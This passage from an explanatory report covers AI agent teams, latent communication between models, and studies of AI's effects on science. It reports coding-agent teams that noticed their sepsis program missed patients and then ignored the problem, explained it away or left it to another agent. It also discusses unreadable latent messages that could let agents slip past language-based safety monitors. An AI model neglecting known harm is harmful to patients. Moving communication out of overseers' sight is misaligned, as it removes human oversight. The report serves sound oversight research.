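A team can also miss a problem because no member thinks it is their job to look for it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

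With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

The manager had divided the work into eight parts, and the coders mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. Teams that did discover the problem were also less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in human bystanders.

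Across five Claude models, single agents did 24 percentage points better than teams on average. The gap fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically explain about 84% of the gap. That figure depends on how another Claude model classified the transcripts. The model had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its classifications. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

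Several obvious remedies did not reliably help. Teams still fell short when agents reviewed one another's code, even when the agents were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety did not solve the problem either. A group chat helped the newer models somewhat on the sepsis task, but it did not help consistently across tasks.

In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. This safety lead made the agents more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found. The specification did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious. On the recommender task, the combination brought most models close to single-agent performance, although Opus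 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

People reading a team's messages could easily miss this kind of failure. If no agent runs the final test, there may be no worrying result to report, and each coder may accurately describe their own part. A reviewer would have to know which test to expect and notice that it was missing.

Testing a model on its own doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave. Testing a team on only one task may not be enough either. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, about 3 points, on the recommender task.

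## Experiments in which models exchange internal states instead of text

Agora's agents shared their findings in ordinary language and code, so a person with enough time could follow them. Other researchers are testing whether AI models can work together through latent communication, in which one model sends another the numbers it has computed internally instead of a written message. If research agents adopted this method, more reading time would no longer help people follow their discussions, because the messages would contain no text.

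### How a model turns text into numbers and back

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, which might contain 4,096 numbers in a mid-sized model. The list passes through a few dozen layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the preceding text. The adjusted list is called a hidden state. The word "bank" always starts with the same embedding, but its hidden state after "river" differs from its hidden state after "savings".

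Layers take account of earlier text through a process called attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them shorter lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, K and V contain the keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

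To write the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

When a model picks a token, it discards the alternatives. Suppose an agent planning a proof gives "induction" a probability of 45% and "contradiction" 40%. If it writes "induction", another agent that reads only that word cannot tell that "contradiction" was almost as likely, although the first agent's hidden state contained both options.

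Text often loses less than this example suggests. A second copy of the same model that reads everything the first copy has read and written will compute the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors, because they depend only on the text, so it will find the near-tie too. Information is lost mainly when the receiver has not seen the sender's sources, when it is a different model, or when the sender worked through some steps without writing them down.

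### How much a hidden state can hold

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much.

KV caches are larger still. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) gives the cache dimensions for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each token, the model stores a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, in each of 8 groups in each of 36 layers. That makes 73,728 numbers, or about 147,000 bytes.

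These figures measure storage, not useful information. A photograph of a page takes up far more space than the text on it but may add no useful information. Likewise, many different hidden states lead to the same next word, and the last few bits of each number in a hidden state may never affect what the model does.

Experiments with messages of different sizes also suggest that capacity rarely limits performance. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) describes a game-playing system in which a slow model sends internal states to a fast one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the system scored 296 with messages of four states, 628 with eight and 259 with sixteen. A system trained with eight states but run with sixteen scored 720, so scores did not consistently rise or fall with message size. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) proposes compressing the caches that agents exchange. *Do Latent Channels Actually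 Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports that compressed caches did as well as full ones or better on several tests.

### Passing hidden states through an adapter

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a system called Interlat, which they compare to telepathy. One model makes a plan and another carries it out. As the planner writes, the system saves its last-layer hidden state from just before each token. It then inserts these states into the other model's input, in the place where the embeddings of the plan's words would normally go:

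E = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), h₁, h₂, …, h_L, e(xⱼ)]

Here e(x) is the embedding of token x, h₁ to h_L are the hidden states, and xᵢ and xⱼ mark the start and end of the message. The receiver has only learned to process embeddings, so a small network called an adapter converts the hidden states first.

The receiver also needs training. Du and colleagues trained it to solve the task, to respond differently to the right message than to a message from another task, and to behave much as it would with the written plan. During training, they randomly replaced part of the message with the embeddings of the plan's words so that the receiver could learn the new format gradually. The planner can come from another model family if the receiver is trained on that planner's hidden states.

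Interlat was tested on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that a model carries out through text commands. The table shows success rates on the kinds of tasks used in training and on new ones.

| What the acting model had | Qwen2.5-7B, familiar tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | Llama 3.1-8B, familiar tasks | Llama 3.1-8B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
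| The same plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Full training on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The written plan barely helped in most cases, so beating it is weak evidence that hidden states work better than text. Full training on written plans is a stronger comparison, and it reduces the lead of hidden states to between 1 and 3 points on familiar tasks and half a point or less on new ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, hidden states scored lower overall than training on written plans (36.9% versus 38.4%) but slightly higher on the hardest problems.

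Du and colleagues also report a speed-up of up to 24 times, but this compares short latent messages with long ones, not with text. Cutting the message to eight hidden states reduced the time to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, but it also reduced success on new tasks from 65% to 57%, which is worse than sending no message. Training the planner to compress its messages raised success to 60%, still slightly below the no-message result.

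### Handing over the whole cache

LatentMAS, a system described by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, also removes the words from each agent's own reasoning. In one version, four agents called the planner, critic, refiner and solver work on a question in turn:

1. The planner reads the question and the instructions for its role.
2. Instead of picking a token, it multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, which makes the state resemble an embedding, and uses the result as its next input. It can repeat this up to 80 times.
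3. The system copies the planner's KV cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
4. The critic and refiner work in the same way, and only the solver writes anything down.

The method requires no training, because the system can calculate the matrix from the model's existing input and output tables. But all the agents have to be copies of one model. Another model's cache may have a different shape, and even if the shape matches, the numbers may not mean the same thing.

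Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and coding, using open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They report that teams using LatentMAS were up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and than teams that communicate in text. The LatentMAS teams also wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens and finished at least four times faster.

The process is faster because three of the four agents write no text. The accuracy gain is less consistent. On one set of easy science questions, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's score from 96.4% with text to 98.6%, but Qwen3-8B's score fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Across all nine sets, the four-agent chain's average accuracy gain over text was 2.8%.

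### Translating caches between different models

When two different models exchange internal states, one model's states must be converted into a form the other can use. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a network that converts one model's KV cache and blends it with the receiving model's own. The paper reports better accuracy and efficiency than exchanging text across a range of tasks and models. *Latent Cache Flow* points out that such networks are large and take a lot of compute to train, and that they convert the cache token by token, so both models must read identical text. The second drawback matters for automated research because agents that divide up a project usually read different things.

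*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces dense alignment, a method that can also work when the receiver has not seen the sender's text. The translator trains in two stages. First, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's keys and values into the ones the receiver would have computed itself. It then trains on mathematics and science problems until the receiver can use the converted cache to answer them. In half of this training, the receiver doesn't see the question and has to rely on the cache.

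The two models may have different numbers of layers, so the translator pairs layers at similar relative depths. Keys also encode each token's position, which the translator removes before the conversion and adds back in the receiver's format. Each pair of models needs its own two translators, one for each direction.

Chen and colleagues tested six combinations of three Qwen3 models and one pair from different families. The next table gives their results for Qwen3-8B sending to Qwen3-4B when both models could see the question. The translator had trained on problems like those in the first three rows.

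| Test | Receiver alone | Text | Cache-to-Cache | Dense alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 82.4% | 89.4% | 72.5% | 91.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 44.2% | 63.2% | 37.4% | 83.4% |
| School science | 89.2% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| General knowledge | 65.0% | 79.4% | 70.2% | 77.9% |
| Medicine | 47.7% | 66.5% | 55.1% | 66.3% |
| Elementary science | 88.0% | 87.0% | 77.2% | 89.6% |
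| Estimated computation (trillion operations) | 9.2 | 33.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Dense alignment used less than a quarter of the computation that text needed, although the estimate leaves out the translator and the overhead of moving the data. It also did much better on competition mathematics, but its translator had been trained on worked solutions to similar problems, and the text version had not. Text did better on two of the three kinds of question that were not part of the training.

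When the receiver couldn't see the question, dense alignment scored 91% on school mathematics, compared with 28% for text. Text also scored close to random guessing on the multiple-choice tests, which suggests that the written messages often left out the answer options. A sender could have avoided much of this loss by copying the question into its message.

A test with three agents was fairer to text in this respect. Two agents each read some documents, and the third was asked a question that required evidence from both sets. Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time with translated caches from Qwen3-8B, and 24% of the time with the complete documents as text. Missing information cannot explain the gap, because the text contained all the evidence. However, the translator had been trained on this task for 5,000 steps, so its output may have conveyed how to answer such questions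 as well as what the documents said.

Khare avoids training by using models whose caches happen to have the same shape. CacheFuse, the resulting method, blends the two caches number by number:

fused cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

With θ around a half, Qwen3-4B scored 91.7% on school science when it received internal states from Qwen3-8B, compared with 90.2% when the larger model sent a one-sentence hint. It began answering 12.2 times sooner than with the hint, but finished only about 1.5 times sooner because it still had to write the answer. When the smaller model helped the larger one, text gave more accurate results on all four tests. Khare reports results at the best value of θ for each test, which favours the method.

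### Whether the message matters

A better score does not prove that the receiver used what the sender worked out. An extra cache might help simply by changing how the receiver processes the question, whatever the cache contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different problem. The swapped cache has the same format and comes from the same model, so only the match with the question changes:

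value of the right message = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with a swapped cache

They first tested LatentMAS on a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw four facts linking nonsense names to nonsense words, and the receiver had to pick the name that went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25%, roughly chance. With a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the correct choice for that other question, so the receiver was clearly using the cache's contents.

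They then used ordinary test questions, which the receiver could see for itself.

| Qwen3-8B with LatentMAS | Right cache | Cache from another problem |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| School science | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medicine | 75.2% | 74.8% |

Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tests, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a benefit of 2.8 points or more from having the right cache. They chose that limit because it was the average gain that LatentMAS claimed over text. One combination showed a benefit of 1.5 points. Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, showed no benefit, but its results were too uncertain to rule out a gain of 2.8 points.

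On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache about another patient's case lowered it by only 0.4. Testing only with zeros would have made the message look more important than it was.

The result is plausible because the sender and receiver were copies of one model looking at the same question, so the sender had little to add. There was also little room to improve on the mathematics and science questions, where every model except Mistral-Nemo-12B scored at least 88%. The medical test left more room, since a quarter of the answers were wrong, but the right cache still made no clear difference.

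Zhang and Emu used a similar method and separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of receiving the right one. The table gives their results for LatentMAS in percentage points.

| Model and test | Total change in accuracy | Change from any message | Extra change from the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
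| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

More than half of the largest gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The rest of the gain is some evidence that the message's content matters on harder questions, but it comes from only 60 problems, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.5 points. On school mathematics, the larger study by Cheng and colleagues found a benefit of 1.5 points for the same model, compared with 5.2 in the smaller study.

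*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing the transfer of internal states between agents did not hurt performance in mathematics and science, and sometimes improved it. On coding, teams that exchanged internal states beat single agents. Teams that communicated in text did much better than both but took longer.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the made-up-facts test on the released version of Cache-to-Cache, with Qwen2.5-7B sending to Qwen3-8B. The receiver scored about 23% whether it was given the right cache or a swapped one, so they detected no transfer of the facts. A third system, which passes on the cache from only some layers, gained about 9 points from the right cache. They tested one version of each system, and a translator trained for the task might do better.

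Stronger evidence that internal messages can carry useful content comes from diffusion language models, which revise a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the evidence for science questions between two such agents. The answering agent answered 73% of questions correctly without a message, 81% with matching messages and 47% with messages about other questions. Each message contained 512 numbers. A single exchange shortly before the answer worked better than four exchanges along the way, raising accuracy to 88%. Gazzaev and colleagues did not compare these messages with text messages.

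Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, compared text with latent messages, which pass a model's hidden states directly to another model, expecting to find that models have ideas they can't fully express in words. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a hidden state into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Putting a message into words and having a model read it again destroyed 88% of the original features and created different ones. Yet on tasks that required recognising concepts across languages, latent messages did as well as text but never better. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly described the form of the text, such as its wording, and had little to do with the task. Latent messages might still have an advantage on harder tasks.

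Together, the tests show that a latent message can deliver facts the receiver lacks. Research agents often have facts their teammates don't have, such as the result of an experiment they have just run. But an agent could usually state that result in a sentence, and so far there is little evidence that its hidden states would help teammates more than the sentence would. All of these tests used small open models, so stronger models could behave differently.

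### What people could no longer read

In a LatentMAS team, the plan, the critic's objections and the refiner's changes stay inside caches. A person sees only the question and the solver's answer. If the answer is wrong, nobody can look up whether the critic noticed the mistake and the solver ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues relied on a readable record of agents' exchanges to work out why teams of coding agents had missed patients with sepsis.

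Other methods remove less of the text that people can read. In the full-length version of Interlat, the hidden states come from a plan that the planner also writes in words, so a company could keep the written copy, but the compressed version produces no words. With dense alignment, the sender reads a text but writes nothing. People can still read the same text, but not the reasoning that the sender would otherwise have written down.

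*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that one benefit of a shared language is that bystanders can read it. It mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two AI agents identified each other as machines and switched from speech to a code made of sounds. Software built for such a code can turn the sounds back into words, but nobody has a comparable dictionary for hidden states. Agent-native research artifacts are also designed for machines, but people can read the files.

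Researchers can already extract some information from latent messages. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* analyses a team of four agents and finds that their hidden states reveal the kind of task and each agent's role almost perfectly. Some hidden states also indicate whether an answer is correct, but the same signal appears in a model working alone. From this information, a supervisor could learn that a message comes from the critic and concerns mathematics, but not what the critic objected to.

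Researchers can also apply a model's normal output step to a hidden state and list the words it makes most likely. Du and colleagues did this to measure how many alternatives the hidden states kept open, not to reconstruct the messages. A supervisor could also give the cache to a second copy of the receiver and ask it questions. This might work for things the supervisor thinks to ask about, since receivers in the test with made-up facts could retrieve a specific fact from a cache. But the second copy could leave something out or get it wrong.

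Gazzaev and colleagues point out that supervisors can test a message without translating it. In one experiment, they changed a fact that only the sender could see, and the receiver's answer changed to match every time. A supervisor could use the same method to check whether an agent's decision depended on, say, a patient's age. But the supervisor would first have to suspect that age mattered, whereas a written message can reveal a reason nobody had thought of.

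Agents in use today still seem to communicate mostly in text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) states that every deployed system of cooperating language models does so, and *Latent Cache Flow* says much the same about today's agents, but neither offers a survey as evidence. Anthropic relies on transcripts to monitor its own agents, which suggests that those agents leave readable records, but outsiders can't rule out that companies use latent communication in private experiments.

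### The incentive to switch

Latent communication can save much of the time and computing power that agents use to write and read messages. The benefit depends on how much of their time agents spend communicating. If a research agent runs experiments for 60 minutes and then exchanges messages for two minutes, eliminating the messages would make its work only about 3% faster. The saving would be far larger for agents that mostly reason and consult one another, for example while working on a proof.

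Latent messages also take up much more space than text. Chen and colleagues estimate 27 to 30 megabytes for each of theirs, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for a text message. Messages of that size are manageable within one data centre, but a cache grows with the amount of text it encodes. If an agent running on Qwen3-8B had read 100,000 tokens, its full cache would occupy about 15 gigabytes, compared with less than a megabyte for the text.

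Compatibility is a more serious obstacle. Text works between any two models and still works after one of them is replaced, but a company that wanted ten different models to exchange caches in both directions would need 90 translators of the kind Chen and colleagues built. It would also have to train more whenever it added or replaced a model. Without such translators, even small differences between models can make the exchange fail. Deng and colleagues gave a model a passage with the answer blanked out and let it consult another model's cache of the complete passage. When both were copies of the same model, the receiver found the answer 56% of the time without any training and 70% after a little training. When the cache came from another model family, the receiver never found the answer more than 8% of the time.

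Most of this obstacle disappears when the agents are identical. Wen and colleagues' agents were all copies of one model, as are the agents in many other AI research teams. Outside users of such a model usually can't access its hidden states, as Du and colleagues note, but the company that built it can. The companies furthest along in automating AI research could therefore adopt latent communication most easily.

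Companies whose agents exchange internal states instead of text would lose a convenient way to find mistakes, which would hurt their business as well as safety. Engineers debug a team of agents by reading the agents' messages to each other. Du and colleagues acknowledge that unreadable messages make debugging and monitoring harder, and that agents could use them to get around safety systems that check language. A company whose agents often fail has a good reason to keep text, but that reason will weaken if the agents become more reliable.

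A compromise would be to let agents exchange caches and have another model write a summary for people, much as Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents' long records. Writing the summary in parallel need not slow the agents down. But a person who doubted the summary would have no original text to check it against.

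## Studies of the scientific literature since researchers adopted AI

Most scientists still publish papers that people can read, so metascience researchers can look for the effects of AI across millions of documents. Almost all the papers they have studied come from people using AI as a tool, not from autonomous agents. These people were not randomly assigned to use AI, so they may differ from other scientists in ways that also affect their work.

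### Output per scientist

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model classified each paper as using AI or not, based on its title and abstract. Measured against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI-based papers, or 0.75% of the total.

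Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The gaps remained in comparisons of scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the gaps.

Part of the gap in output could arise because scientists were classified as AI users if at least one of their papers used AI. Someone with more papers has more chances to have written one that did. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 7% for a scientist with ten.

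Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed the same authors over time using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of them.

After authors first showed signs of using AI, they posted more papers than similar authors who showed none. The increase was 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and other fields), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law). Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English.

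These figures may also be too high. The method can detect AI use only when an author posts a paper, so it tends to date adoption to the start of a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

A large rise in output per author should also show up in the total number of papers. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth elsewhere had increased only slightly. Authors who had posted before 2020 were putting their names on more papers, but their output was almost flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Larger teams therefore explain much of the apparent gain.

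Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems either. Brand also had AI agents check 4,800 proofs for errors, expecting to find fewer in recent papers if mathematicians were using AI to check their work. If anything, the error rate rose in 2025. The agents were imperfect, but many of the errors they reported were simple enough that a current model could have caught them before mathematicians posted their papers.

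### Whether research topics are narrowing

Hao and colleagues also found that AI-based papers collectively covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. They represented each paper as a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar topics, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI-based papers. The most likely reason they found was that scientists use AI mostly where data are plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI-based study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which may mean that more groups were doing overlapping work without knowing it.

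The 4.63% figure is a difference between two groups of papers, not between science before and after AI. Papers that share any one method would probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. AI-based papers also make up less than 1% of the sample, so they cannot have narrowed science as a whole by close to 4.63%.

Studies of the whole literature give mixed results. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference between pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. They looked for trends that changed after 2022 and didn't try to identify which papers used AI. Physics and mathematics stayed as diverse as before. Computer science had been narrowing steadily since well before ChatGPT.

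Much of the apparent acceleration in the narrowing of health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard statements, such as those on licensing and authors' roles. The trend became much flatter when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases of this kind. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), based on 16,591 papers, reports no extra narrowing after 2022 in the subfields that had used AI most.

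In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found that papers had become more repetitive. They searched more than 26,000 papers from eight fields for passages that closely resembled work from the previous five years. They compared every paper with the same number of earlier ones, so that growth in the literature alone could not produce more matches. The share of text with a match rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. A quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one such match. Pairs of passages that made the same scientific claim also became more common.

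Both results can be right. Almost 99% of the text still had no match in 2025, so even a tripling of near-repetitions would hardly change the average difference between random papers. The rise in near-repetitions began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Something other than language models probably started it, though they may have added to it since.

There is also evidence that AI broadens what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists were 12% more likely to cite books after adopting language models, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and less famous.

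### Novelty and creativity

An individual paper can be original even if AI-based papers as a group concentrate on a few topics. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't, all published between 2004 and 2024. They searched for AI papers by keyword, then used language models to remove false matches and sort the papers by how they used AI.

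AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers to be in the top tenth of their field for citing unusual combinations of sources. They were also 5 points more likely to introduce a term that later papers reused. Ding and colleagues define creativity as a combination of novelty and citations. On their four measures of creativity, AI papers were 5 to 12 points more likely to rank in the top tenth. These comparisons adjust for field, year, team size and other differences. Without those adjustments, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new term.

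The advantage varied widely with how scientists used AI. Papers that applied an existing AI model had the biggest advantage in unusual combinations, at 19.1 points, but one of only 2.3 points in new terms. Papers that adapted a model to a scientific problem had an advantage of 12 points in unusual combinations and 10.2 points in new terms.

The first measure probably favours AI papers. A biologist who uses a standard neural network may cite a machine-learning conference alongside a biology journal, which can make routine work look novel. The smaller advantage in new terms is therefore better evidence of new ideas, though a new term may not describe an important idea. AI has also been fashionable, which could raise citations regardless of quality.

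### Grant proposals

Funding decisions influence research before anyone writes a paper. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4,100 proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF) from two large American universities. These confidential proposals dated from 2021 to 2025 and included rejected ones. The researchers also studied about 131,000 public awards from the two agencies.

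A study of NIH and NSF grant proposals estimated AI use from the wording of abstracts, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did. It compared proposals by the same scientist to remove fixed differences between scientists, such as ability. Proposals with more signs of AI were more like the projects that the agency had funded the year before. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use lowered an award's rank for distinctiveness by about 4 percentile points at the NIH and 5 at the NSF.

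At the NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding 4 percentage points higher. The funded projects produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but the number of highly cited papers was not significantly higher. Qian and colleagues found no such associations at the NSF.

Qian and colleagues tested whether AI had only made the proposals sound more conventional, without changing the ideas. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the distinctiveness scores hardly changed, so the projects themselves seem to have been more conventional. But AI may not be the cause, because scientists may use it more when they are proposing conventional projects.

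The 5% gain is much smaller than the 36% to 60% in the preprint study, although the two measure different things. Qian and colleagues suggest that AI has so far sped up writing more than it has sped up experiments, data collection and coordination.

### Missing null results

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that AI models seldom propose null hypotheses. A null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that a promising drug does not lower blood pressure. If tests support it, other scientists can stop pursuing the idea.

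Researchers gave 26 models research questions from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had each model propose hypotheses. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses based on their own work. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which covered 25,139 hypotheses.

Human authors proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors proposed one, no model did. The authors may have had early results that the models lacked, which could explain some of the difference. Giving the models more background or web access did not close the gap.

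Older models also tended to propose similar hypotheses. Reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those of the human authors, but people could still narrow the range by choosing which ones to pursue. The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed likely to be true and resembled their own work, while novelty mattered less. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI's hypotheses, regardless of how they rated them. All the participants knew the ideas came from AI, so some of this reluctance may reflect their attitude to AI.

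AI models were poor substitutes for the scientists as judges. They rated almost everything fairly good and scored AI's hypotheses as more novel than people's. DeepSeek R1, for example, gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 out of 9 for novelty and human ones 6.2. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, choosing the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time.

Bao and colleagues then measured how often null results appeared in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. A classifier checked every sentence for a statement of no effect, no relationship or no difference. The share of abstracts with such a statement had been rising, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged scientists to report failures. It fell after ChatGPT's release, especially in medicine, where AI-related research was more common.

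Only the timing connects this rise to language models, because the analysis did not compare papers written with and without them. AI polishing probably does not fully explain the rise, since the share of null statements did not change when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts. Scientists may have asked AI for ideas and received few null hypotheses. They may also have moved towards large datasets, which make even small effects statistically significant.

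### Why more papers need not mean more discoveries

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that AI could increase the number of papers while slowing discovery. They start with the period before language models. Between 1900 and 2015, the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold, but the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

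Their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When too many appear, readers rely on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also reward scientists for publishing often, which favours safe projects. AI makes papers easier to produce but does not give anyone more time to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

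Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to get through peer review if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers have therefore lost a rough way to decide which papers deserve attention, which would make the delay worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor had found that errors in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They warn that later researchers can waste years building on such errors, and that AI that predicts well without explaining anything could keep scientists using a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, for example, predicted the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits.

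The evidence that progress has slowed does not show why. Extra research effort from AI should help if discoveries are simply getting harder, as the growth models assume, but AI could make the problem worse if the cause is an excess of papers. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder problems explain only part of the slowdown, because new tools and new fields keep creating easier questions. A reader of their essay objected that it described the AI of 2025, whereas AI leaders' promises were about much more capable future systems.

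### Discoveries in 2026

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) covers newer AI. It tracks discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether their pace changed around January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

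| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Many of the new flaws were minor, but in cURL, a tool for transferring data, the number rated above low severity rose from 2 to 14. Some of the overall increase may come from people spending more on the search. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw is found, so that gap may shrink.

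In mathematics, output rose faster than measurable progress. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, and Brand's June analysis could have captured only part of that rise. METR found that people had used AI to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The case for acceleration is stronger now, because in November Anthropic staff used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which METR had counted as open, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof.

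METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, with no recent jump. AI set a record for training an image classifier quickly, but the improvement was not unusually large.

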